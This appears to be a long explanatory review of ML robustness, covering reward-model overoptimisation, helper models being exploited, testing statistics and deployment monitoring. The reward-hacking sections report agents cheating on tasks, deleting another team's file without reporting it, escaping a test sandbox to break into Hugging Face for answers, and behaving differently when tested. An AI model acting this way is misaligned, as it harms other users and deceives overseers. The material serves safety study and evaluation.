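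*Robustness to scaling down* means that safety does not depend on the system being very capable. Garrabrant's example is a system that acts only in ways that its simulated humans would approve of. If it predicted people perfectly, it would do only what real people approve of, but if its predictions are poor, the errors may multiply as many simulated people build on each other's work, and the system may pursue a seemingly random goal.

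A system has *robustness to relative scale* if its safety does not depend on its parts being about equally capable. For example, if one part suggests plans and another checks them for faults, making only the first part much more capable may lead it to produce plans that exploit the second part's blind spots.

Garrabrant worries about any proposal that lacks these properties, partly because he expects capabilities to grow quickly. But he accepts that developers may have to rely on systems that lack them and be careful not to push those systems too far.

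### Optimisation against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, has a suggester and a checker of this kind. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which they would prefer. Training then adjusts the language model, called the policy, to produce answers the reward model scores highly. These include both good answers and ones the reward model overrates, and the training procedure cannot distinguish between them.

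Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, explain what can go wrong. In the mildest case, the score is the true quality *X* plus an independent random error *Z*. If both are normally distributed with mean zero, the expected quality of an answer with score *s* is

*s* · Var(*X*) / (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)).

When the variance of the error is a third of the variance of the quality, quality rises by three quarters of any rise in the score, so it never falls as the score rises.

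Quality can fall only if the relation between score and quality changes. For example, the answers that people compared might have been 50 to 300 words long, with the longer ones usually better. A reward model that learned "longer is better" would be right about those answers but would also favour an answer of 3,000 words. Optimisation then causes a distribution shift by making the policy's answers longer, which moves them out of the distribution on which the reward model was trained.

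Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

One method, best-of-*n*, generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. For both, Gao and colleagues measured how far the answers had moved from the original policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. For best-of-*n* it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that the gold score followed

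*d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-*n*, and *d*(*α* − *β* ln *d*) for reinforcement learning,

where *α* and *β* depend on the method and on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. With best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = *α*/2*β*. If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.2, quality would peak at *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and generating more would make the chosen answer worse on average.

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller *β*, so they could withstand more optimisation. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

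A larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is some evidence against the worry about relative scale, but Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes and thought neither policy was capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warn that their formulas may break down for models that can do so.

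The experiment also leaves out the mistakes of human judges, because the gold model is correct by definition. People may prefer an answer that only looks right, and a perfect copy of their preferences would reward it too.

Later work has extended these results. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula, which accounts for how much preference data the proxy was trained on, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same formula as in reinforcement learning, so removing the reward model does not prevent overoptimisation.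 Correcting for answer length did not help and may have made it worse.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) treats these failures as adversarial examples. It trains a policy to find poor and unusual answers that a reward model scores highly, then adds them to the reward model's training data. The search reliably found such answers even for a reward model with 340 billion parameters, and training on them reduced later exploitation.

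### Cheating on tasks

Models also exploit tests and scoring programs that people wrote by hand. Researchers call this reward hacking, whether the reward is learned or written. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

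These are some of the results, from Gray Swan and InternetUA:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceX) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Current training methods do not inevitably produce frequent cheating, since rates differ widely even between models from one developer. But a rate of 0.8% would still mean 8,000 cases in a million similar runs. A model that recognises a test may also behave better in it than in ordinary use.

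*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. The tracker cannot confirm this from ordinary tasks alone, but serious cases have occurred. According to InternetUA, in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

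Cheating also makes capability tests misleading, because a model may appear to have solved a difficult problem when it has only exploited a flaw in the task. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, models had to find hidden strings of text by a set route. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models took shortcuts or prohibited actions, and that GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%.

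### An argument that alignment needs adversarial robustness

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, Adam Gleave and Euan McLean of FAR.AI argue that exploitable models threaten most plans for aligning advanced AI. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Most plans use "helper" models to train or check the main model.
2. A moderately determined search can find inputs on which any current model fails, unless its task is trivial.
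3. Helpers will probably still have this weakness when the main model becomes very powerful.
4. Where fooling the helper pays, the main model or its training procedure will find such inputs.
5. The helper will then reward or approve behaviour that the developers do not want.

It follows that developers need either helpers that withstand such a search or methods that tolerate a helper's failure.

Attacks on image classifiers, language models and Go programs support the claim about current models, but the claim about future models is a forecast. Gleave and McLean estimate a 20% chance of solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of solving it afterwards, and a 35% chance of never solving it. By "solving" they mean only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe.

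How much a main model gains from fooling its helper depends on the alignment method. Gleave and McLean give these subjective ratings:

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| AI-assisted oversight, such as debates between models | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
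| Imitation extended by letting copies of a model answer each other's questions | High | Low | Medium |
| Audits of a finished model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Imitation is fairly safe because training a model to copy examples does little to reward deception, but its performance stops at about the human level. An audit provides no training signal if developers use it only once. But if an expensive model fails an audit, the company will probably adjust the training and try again rather than discard it, which gives the model several chances to pass without being safe.

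Gleave and McLean would rather design alignment methods that tolerate faulty helpers than make the helpers robust, because a lot of research on robustness has made only modest progress. Developers could keep the main model from querying its auditors, or use several very different checks so that at least one may catch a problem. They could also regularly return the main model to an earlier version and retrain it with the latest helper. The helper could then be fooled by a trick once, as long as the same trick didn't work again.

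### Limited optimisation, fresh feedback and average-case reliability

The curves from Gao and colleagues suggest that developers could stop optimising before quality falls, though they would need an independent measure of quality to know when to stop. Developers commonly limit optimisation with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. In the experiments, this worked like stopping early and did not improve the quality achievable at a given distance from the starting point. Keeping that distance small does not guarantee safety, because a small but well-aimed change to a policy can alter its behaviour substantially. The limit is least helpful when developers want abilities far beyond those of the starting model.

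Fresh feedback offers a way to go further. If people regularly judge the policy's latest answers, they will see the ones that exploit the reward model and can correct it. The reward model then needs to be accurate only for the answers that the current policy produces, not for every possible answer. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing a distance *d* into *k* equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If *α* and *β* stay the same, the final score becomes

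*d*(*α* − *β* ln *d* + *β* ln *k*),

an improvement of *βd* ln *k*. Taken literally, the formula implies that four rounds could reach a peak four times as high, at four times the distance. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds, and they had not tested it.

On this view, a lack of robustness mainly raises the number of human judgements that training needs. That number could be manageable if each correction also fixes many similar errors, but impractical if people have to correct most errors one by one. Adversarial training of image classifiers and language models is a discouraging precedent, since new attacks kept working after many corrections. New feedback also helps only if people can recognise a bad answer. If a policy writes code or proofs too complex for its judges, their feedback may reinforce its errors.

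A more basic objection is that reliability on the inputs a system meets in use may be enough. A chatbot can have many weaknesses that users won't run into unless they search hard for them. *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to Be Adversarially Robust?* (2023) questions whether safety requires more than reliability in ordinary use. It quotes John Wentworth's argument that measures which seem roughly right break down under strong optimisation, but finds it "non obvious" that the conclusion follows. A reply to the post argues that the adversarial pressure comes from the system itself, or from the training search that produces it. This is persuasive for a reward model, because training selects answers by the scores the model gives them. It is weaker for a finished chatbot, unless the chatbot is searching for ways past some check.

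The consequences of exploiting a reward model also depend on which mistakes the model makes. Gleave and McLean imagine a self-driving car that gets 1 point for reaching its destination, loses 10 for a crash, and mistakenly gets 3 for circling the block whenever it sees certain stickers on road signs. The car would waste its passengers' time but still have a strong incentive not to crash. Developers could therefore concentrate on making the crash penalty robust and tolerate errors in the rest of the reward. That requires knowing in advance which errors are harmless, and the Anthropic study suggests that learning to cheat in training can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere.

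## Measuring robustness before release

A robustness claim states that a named system will keep a certain level of performance under certain changes. "The pneumonia classifier copes with blurred images" is too vague to test. To make it testable, the supplier has to choose the change, its severity, the performance measure and the pass mark, much as in Freiesleben and Grote's definition:

| Choice | Example |
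|---|---|
| Change | Blur from patients who move during the X-ray |
| Severity | Every level up to the strongest blur in last year's images from the five hospitals that plan to buy |
| Performance measure | Share of pneumonia patients whom the classifier detects |
| Pass mark | At least 90% at every level |

The test also needs enough images. Suppose the classifier detects 91% of 1,000 pneumonia patients at the strongest level of blur. The 95% margin of error is about 1.8 points, so the true rate could be 89.2%, which is below the pass mark. With 5,000 patients, the margin would be 0.8 points, and the same result would support the claim. The supplier should make all these choices before seeing any results.

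An altered example is useful only if its correct answer stays the same. O'Reilly's *Robustness*, a textbook chapter, therefore recommends applying a change and then discarding any example that has changed too much. For sentences, it uses one language model to check that the new version is fluent and another to check that it is close in meaning to the original. Such filters make mistakes. Given "Hate is the opposite of love", the chapter's program accepts "Hate is the reverse of love" but also "Hate is the opposite of beloved". One reason may be an error in the printed code, which subtracts the two fluency scores in the wrong order and so accepts sentences that have become much less fluent. It is safer to have people check a sample as well.

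### Artificial corruptions

A corruption suite applies a fixed list of changes to an existing test set. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known suite, ImageNet-C, which is built from ImageNet's validation images. It has 15 corruptions in four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as pixelation. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 conditions.

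Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each model with AlexNet, an early neural network. A model's corruption error for one corruption is

CE = (sum of the model's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities).

The average over the 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE, and a lower value is better. A second score, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each model's error on clean images from all its error rates. The two scores can disagree, as in this invented example for fog:

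| Error rate, % | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| New model | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 |

Fog adds as many errors for the new model as it did for AlexNet, so the new model's relative corruption error is 150/150, or 100%. Its corruption error still looks like a clear improvement, at 250/350, or 71%.

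The real results were similar. From AlexNet to the later ResNet-50, error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE fell from 100% to 76.7%, but the relative score did not improve. ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes on corrupted images mainly because it made fewer mistakes on all images. Researchers later used effective robustness to make a similar distinction for natural shifts.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. But the mCE weights all 15 corruptions equally, so a buyer should look at the model's error on the ones that matter for the intended use. ResNet-50's corruption error was 57% for brightness changes and 89% for frosted-glass blur.

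Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions in the suite and ask researchers who do so to disclose it. Earlier studies had found that training on one kind of blur did not protect a network against other kinds, so a model trained on these 15 corruptions could score well and still fail on corruptions outside the suite.

Their second suite, ImageNet-P, measures the stability of a model's answers. It turns each image into a sequence of more than 30 frames, for example by sliding the picture sideways one pixel at a time. The flip probability is how often the answer changes from one frame to the next. If it changes at three of the 30 transitions in a 31-frame sequence, the flip probability is 10%. A classifier that always gives the same answer would score a perfect 0%, so accuracy needs to be reported as well.

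### Data from other sites, periods and groups

Artificial corruptions can't reproduce everything that differs between two hospitals. Engineers can instead keep all the data from one site, period or group out of training and use it as the test set. An ordinary random split puts images from every hospital in both the training and test sets, so a shortcut such as the corner mark still works on the test set.

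Engineers who have images from five hospitals can train a model on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat this with each hospital in turn. Suppose the five accuracies are 93%, 92%, 91%, 90% and 80%. The average is about 89%, but a sixth hospital considering a purchase should also ask what was different about the hospital where accuracy was 80%. The supplier will probably train the final product on images from all five, so these accuracies measure how well the training method works, not the exact model for sale.

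The right way to split data into training and test sets depends on what the developer wants to claim. A supplier that wants to sell to new hospitals should hold out whole hospitals, as *WILDS* does for its tumour slides. A hospital that plans to keep using its own classifier should train on older images and test on the most recent year. O'Reilly gives the example of a self-driving car trained mostly on suburban roads and then sold to people in cities. Its developers could hold out data from urban roads to estimate how well the car would drive there, and then add that data to the training set.

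### Rewording and reordering prompts

A common test for language models is to ask the same question in several ways, as *Brittlebench* does. It used a language model and, for the riskiest changes, three human experts to check that the altered questions still had the same answers. The altered question kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases.

The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

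| Model | Typing errors and spacing | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and might do better with more. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026. Still, a single change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases, which is a reason to distrust small differences on a leaderboard.

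*Brittlebench* also splits the variance of a model's results into a part due to the questions and a part due to their wording. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right under every wording, 20 wrong under every wording, and the other 20 right under half the wordings. Its accuracy is 70%, and the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Only the results on the last 20 questions vary with the wording, and they contribute 0.2 × (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.05. Wording therefore accounts for 24% of the variance. For some real models it accounted for as much as half, though the researchers ran each wording only once, so part of that may be random variation between runs.

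Reordering the options in a multiple-choice test shows whether a model relies on their position. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers on a test with four options and otherwise picks A. It scores 70% if the right answers are spread evenly over the four positions, but 100% if the right answer is always A. Shuffling the options would lower the second score to about 70%. To test agents, Rabanser and colleagues changed the order of the fields in tools' responses, the names of parameters and the format of dates. Most agents did about as well as before.

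Some of the sensitivity in older studies may have come from the scoring. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found gaps of up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues argue that rigid scoring often marks correct answers wrong when a model phrases them differently. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. On a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% under standard scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

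Some sensitivity remained when people marked the answers. For 27% of questions, at least one of the 12 templates changed whether the answer was right, and for a set of very hard science questions the figure was 48%. Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and the answer format but not the spelling, so their argument does not explain why typing errors hurt performance in *Brittlebench*.

A language model used as a judge can also be sensitive to the wording of its prompt. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared four models using five versions of the prompt. On a test of factual answers, a model's rank changed in 43% of comparisons between versions, and one model ranged from first place to last. Developers who replace rigid scoring with a judge therefore need to test the judge's prompt as well.

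### Simulation

Simulation lets developers test conditions that are dangerous, rare or expensive to create, such as a child running in front of a self-driving car. It also lets them repeat a situation exactly and change one thing at a time.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents in simulated offices. An agent spends a working day in one of 60 occupations, while language models play its colleagues and customers. In one task, the agent is a television programming director who must deal with a network broadcast that displaces a local show. In two of three runs, the best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one of those runs, it then tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received it.

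The researchers limit what the simulated people can do because those people are part of the measurement. Simulated colleagues act only when something the agent does reaches them or a script triggers them. Each of the agent's turns takes 30 simulated seconds, so a slow model is not at a disadvantage. Software discards any run in which a scripted event did not happen as written. Each task also has a reference run that must pass and about seven deliberately wrong runs that must fail.

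Agents passed 92.8% of checks that needed only technical skill, but 61.3% of those that called for discretion and fairness. More reasoning reduced failures to act by 30% and failures to hold back by only 10%. The researchers had 54 professionals do the same workdays, and the average agent outperformed them on everything except discretion, where it did no better. The agents' low score for discretion may therefore be partly due to the difficulty of the tasks.

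The tasks are probably harder than average office work, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of four leading models had failed at least once. Results can also depend on the simulator. Barres and colleagues cite studies in which changing only the simulated people changed the agents' scores.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. Researchers use pass@*k* for the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* runs, and pass^*k* for the share that it solves every time. If each run succeeds with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that all *k* succeed is *p^k*. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs would then have a 0.9⁸, or about 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

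This figure assumes that every task has the same 90% chance of success. Suppose instead that the agent always succeeds at 80% of tasks and succeeds half the time at the other 20%. Its average is still 90%, but it solves about 80% of tasks eight times in a row. In practice, chances of success vary widely between tasks, as these results show:

| Agent | Runs per task | Success in a single run | Success in every run | Success in every run if all tasks had equal odds |
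|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, *CoworkerBench* | 3 | 68.2% | 50.0% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5, Thinkingbox | 20 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.03% |
| Kimi-K3, Thinkingbox | 20 | 57.4% | 17.6% | below 0.01% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Thinkingbox | 20 | 51.7% | 10.9% | below 0.01% |

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko et al., 2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 tasks for AI agents, such as changing a booking or processing a refund. After each task, a program checks the company's records to see whether the agent made the right changes and no others. The gap between Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-27B is 15 points on a single run and 37 points over 20 runs.

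*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether an agent always, sometimes or never solves them. On Thinkingbox, Qwen3.8-27B always solved 11% of tasks, sometimes solved 78% and never solved 11%. Retrying can help with tasks that an agent sometimes solves if someone can tell when a run has failed, but not if the agent has already sent a refund to the wrong customer. Some failures recur no matter how often an agent tries. On one class of analytical task in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right.

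How much results vary also depends on the agent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that the share of tasks with varying results ranged from 18% for one agent to 46% for another. Of 24 tasks that passed at least once, only 12 passed every time.

Rabanser and colleagues score consistency as the average across tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which an agent solves a given task. A task the agent always or never solves scores 1, one it solves 80% of the time scores 0.36, and one it solves half the time scores 0. Results varied between runs because of rounding and the way servers group requests, even though the temperature, which controls random word choice, was set to zero for models that allowed it. Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger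 ones.

A highly consistent agent can still be unreliable over a long series of different tasks. For example, an agent that always succeeds at the same 90% of tasks and always fails at the rest is perfectly consistent, but its chance of completing all of eight randomly chosen tasks is only 43%.

### No failures in 3,000 trials

A test with no failures does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

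(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

For 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. If the true failure rate were that high, 3,000 trials would still produce no failures 5% of the time. A system used a million times a day could therefore pass this test and still fail almost 1,000 times a day. A single failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

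Very low failure rates are impractical to establish by testing alone. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Testing would have to run for about 3 billion hours without such an error to show that a system meets this target, which would take 1,000 aircraft in constant flight more than 340 years. Claims of such low rates need other evidence, such as an analysis of how the system could fail and what would limit the damage.

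The trials also have to be independent. If an agent does 100 tasks 30 times each, and each task either always succeeds or always fails, the test effectively has 100 trials, not 3,000. If no failures are seen, the upper limit on the share of failing tasks is about 3%. A classifier that passes at five randomly chosen hospitals could still fail at up to 45% of hospitals, because with that failure rate it would pass at all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Testing more images at the same five hospitals would not reduce this limit.

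The bound applies only if the trials are a fair sample of real use. It does not cover attacks, which require adaptive tests or certificates.

### Variation between training runs

Training also involves chance, for example in a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) ran 186 experiments 100 times each on models that classify images or forecast time series, such as electricity data. Between runs of the same experiment, they changed only the random seed, the number that determines these chance events. They did not test language models.

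One small image classifier's accuracy varied by 11 points between the best and worst seeds after ten passes through the training data, but by only 1.2 points after 200 passes. But one forecasting model became both less accurate and more variable as training continued.

A good average result did not reliably indicate a small spread between runs. Coakley and Gundersen found no significant relation between the two for image classifiers, and a moderate one for forecasting models. Unusually bad results occurred in about 1 of every 100 runs for image classifiers and almost 3 of every 100 for forecasting models. A company that retrained a forecasting model every month would therefore get about one such result every three years. These results were bad relative to the other runs, however, so they might still be good enough to use.

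The results of a robustness test apply only to the model tested. If the supplier of the pneumonia classifier retrains it, even with the same data and settings, the new version needs its own test.

### The upkeep of testing tools

Many teams run these tests with free, open-source software, which needs updating as other software changes. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, examined 28 such tools on GitHub. On 21 January 2026, only five were active, meaning their main version had changed in the previous 180 days. Another 22 were inactive, and the owner of the remaining one had archived it. The median time before a tool first became inactive by this rule was about 3.4 years.

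An inactive tool may still work. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, one of the 22 inactive tools, for its standard scores. But if a tool no longer runs with current software, researchers may be unable to repeat old tests that used it.

Only three of the tools were made for large language models, and most of the tools test only resistance to attacks. This suggests teams have less ready-made software for testing ordinary change. The search may exaggerate the imbalance, though, because Owotogbe and colleagues drew their search terms from 11 established tools, many of which deal with attacks.

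### From test results to real use

Tests with artificial changes cover only what someone thought to change. Engineers could test the pneumonia classifier on every corruption in ImageNet-C without ever moving the corner mark. Images from a held-out hospital might expose the problem even if nobody knew about the mark, but only if that hospital used its portable machine differently.

Scores can also rise because a test has leaked. A model may recall the answers if the questions were in its training data, and an agent with web access may look them up. Rabanser and colleagues recommend tests that generate new versions of each task, for example with different field names or faults. This makes a memorised answer less useful, although a developer can still train a model on the same kinds of change.

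Mistakes in the test can also distort the results. In one customer-service benchmark, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Agents' confidence then matched their results better, because some confident, correct answers had been marked wrong on the faulty tasks.

Recent language models also often say during a test that they suspect they are being tested. If they behave differently when they suspect this, a good result is weaker evidence that they will behave well in real use.

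## Measuring robustness in systems in use

Once a system is in use, its operators see the inputs but may learn the right answers late or never. A bank learns of a default months after approving the loan, and a card company may learn of a fraud only when a customer complains. Engineers therefore often watch for changes in the inputs instead, but these changes correlate only weakly with losses of accuracy, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*.

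The labels that arrive may be a biased sample, because the system influences who gets checked. Suppose the pneumonia classifier raises an alarm for 80 of 100 sick patients, and doctors order further tests only after an alarm. The hospital's records then contain 80 confirmed cases, all of which the classifier caught, so the classifier's sensitivity appears to be 100% when it is really 80%.

The system itself also changes. A company's chatbot that runs on another firm's model may answer differently after the supplier updates the model, and a new prompt or search service can have the same effect. Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners to review 43 requirements for robustness audits, and the practitioners' comments led to one more, about external components and suppliers. One precaution is to rerun a fixed set of questions after every update. Since the questions stay the same, a clear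 change in the score must come from the system or the scoring, not from a change in what users ask.

### Drift detection

Drift is distribution shift that develops while a system is in use. Engineers look for it by comparing recent inputs with reference data, such as the original test set. A two-sample test gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution.

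The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, one of several methods listed in the review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), looks at one number at a time, such as a patient's age. It measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 40% of the reference patients and 25% of the recent ones are under 50, the gap is at least 15 percentage points. With *n* patients in each set, the test raises an alarm at the usual 5% level when the gap exceeds about

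1.36 · √(2/*n*),

which is 19 points for 100 patients, 6 points for 1,000 and 0.6 points for 100,000. A busy system will therefore set off alarms over tiny differences. Testing 200 features every week would also produce about ten false alarms a week even if nothing had changed.

For images, engineers can instead train a classifier to tell reference images from recent ones. If it classifies only half of the held-out images correctly, the test has detected no difference. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring, cites a version of this test for streaming data. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise the source hospital was almost never wrong, so a test of this kind would have detected a move between those hospitals at once, but it would not have shown whether the diagnoses had become worse.

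This invented example shows both ways a test of the inputs can mislead. Each row describes 1,000 patients. The classifier is equally accurate for men and women, and it labels every faint shadow as pneumonia.

| Situation | Women | Images with a faint shadow | Of these, pneumonia | Accuracy | Alarm from the inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference month | 500 | 100 | 80 | 94% | |
| A women's clinic opens nearby | 800 | 100 | 80 | 94% | Yes |
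| Another disease causes most of the faint shadows | 500 | 100 | 20 | 88% | No |

The clinic changes the inputs but does no harm. The other disease makes 60 correct answers wrong without changing how the images look, so no test of the inputs alone could detect the problem.

### Accuracy estimates without labels

The simplest estimate of accuracy without labels is the model's average confidence. If a model gives 600 images a confidence of 95% and 400 a confidence of 70%, its estimated accuracy is 85%. This works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that it is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%, and stays calibrated after the shift. The pneumonia classifier might not stay calibrated at the second hospital, because it can be confidently wrong when the corner mark is missing.

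Importance weighting estimates a model's current accuracy from old labelled data by giving more weight to the kinds of case that have become more common. The classifier in an earlier example correctly classified 96% of adults and 76% of children. If half of the new patients are children, its estimated accuracy is 86%. The method assumes that the probability of each label for a given input has not changed.

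Optimal transport instead assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but the right answers have not. It pairs each new case with an old labelled one and carries the label over. This suits cases where a fault has changed the data, such as when a scanner starts to save darker images.

Leest and colleagues compared these two methods on a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. In one scenario, users became less active. In another, the software failed to match half of the users to their activity records and recorded their activity as zero. The table shows the average error in estimating the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cancellations caught:

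| What changed | Assuming no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity recorded as zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption held. Importance weighting treated users with missing records as if they had stopped listening, though many were still active and likely to stay. When both changes occurred, assuming that nothing had changed gave a better estimate than either method.

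Leest and colleagues propose that engineers reweight old labelled data to match the current users, then introduce the faults they have observed in the live system. The model's score on the altered data estimates its current performance, and removing one fault at a time estimates how much each repair would improve it. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, treating the change in users and the faults separately generally improved both estimates. The method requires software that records which tables and connections have failed, so it can't reproduce a fault that nobody has noticed.

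Disagreement between models can also reveal errors, because when two models disagree about a case, at least one is wrong. If they disagree about 12% of cases, their error rates add up to at least 12%, so at least one model has an error rate of at least 6%. Estimating the actual rates requires an assumption about how often their mistakes coincide. With two possible labels, equal error rates and independent mistakes, each model would be wrong about 6.4% of the time. But two models that both relied on the corner mark would agree at the second hospital and both be wrong.

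Ordinary drift detectors raise false alarms when a shift is harmless, so *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models instead. Its method samples alternative versions of the deployed model, which avoids retraining a large model for every check. The paper proves that the method detects harmful shifts, but only under certain assumptions about how the distribution changes.

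### Audits of labelled samples

Labelling a random sample of recent cases makes all of these assumptions unnecessary, and even a small sample can expose a serious failure. If the second hospital's radiologists labelled 100 images and found 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error would be about 8 points, which would rule out the 94% measured at the first hospital. Smaller drops in accuracy take more labels to detect. Measuring an accuracy of 92% to within 2 points, for example, takes about 700.

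A few true labels can also correct a cheap estimate made from many unlabelled cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a model's predictions as stand-ins for the missing labels and then removes the resulting bias. In its simplest form, such an estimate is

(average estimated error over the unlabelled cases) + (average of true error minus estimated error over the labelled cases).

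Suppose a language model judges a chatbot's answers and marks 5% of 10,000 answers as wrong. People then check 200 other answers chosen at random and find 20 errors. The judge marked only 8 of those errors as wrong, and it marked no correct answers as wrong. It therefore flagged 4% of the sample, while the true rate was 10%, so the correction adds 6 points and the estimate becomes 11%. Its margin of error is about 3.3 points, compared with 4.2 points for the 200 human checks alone. The improvement is modest because this judge misses most errors, and a more accurate judge would narrow the margin further.

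The sample that people check has to represent current use. If they check only answers that users complained about, the correction will be wrong. Finding rare failures also takes a larger or better-targeted sample, since 200 random answers will probably contain no example of an error that occurs once in 10,000.

### Silent runs and small releases

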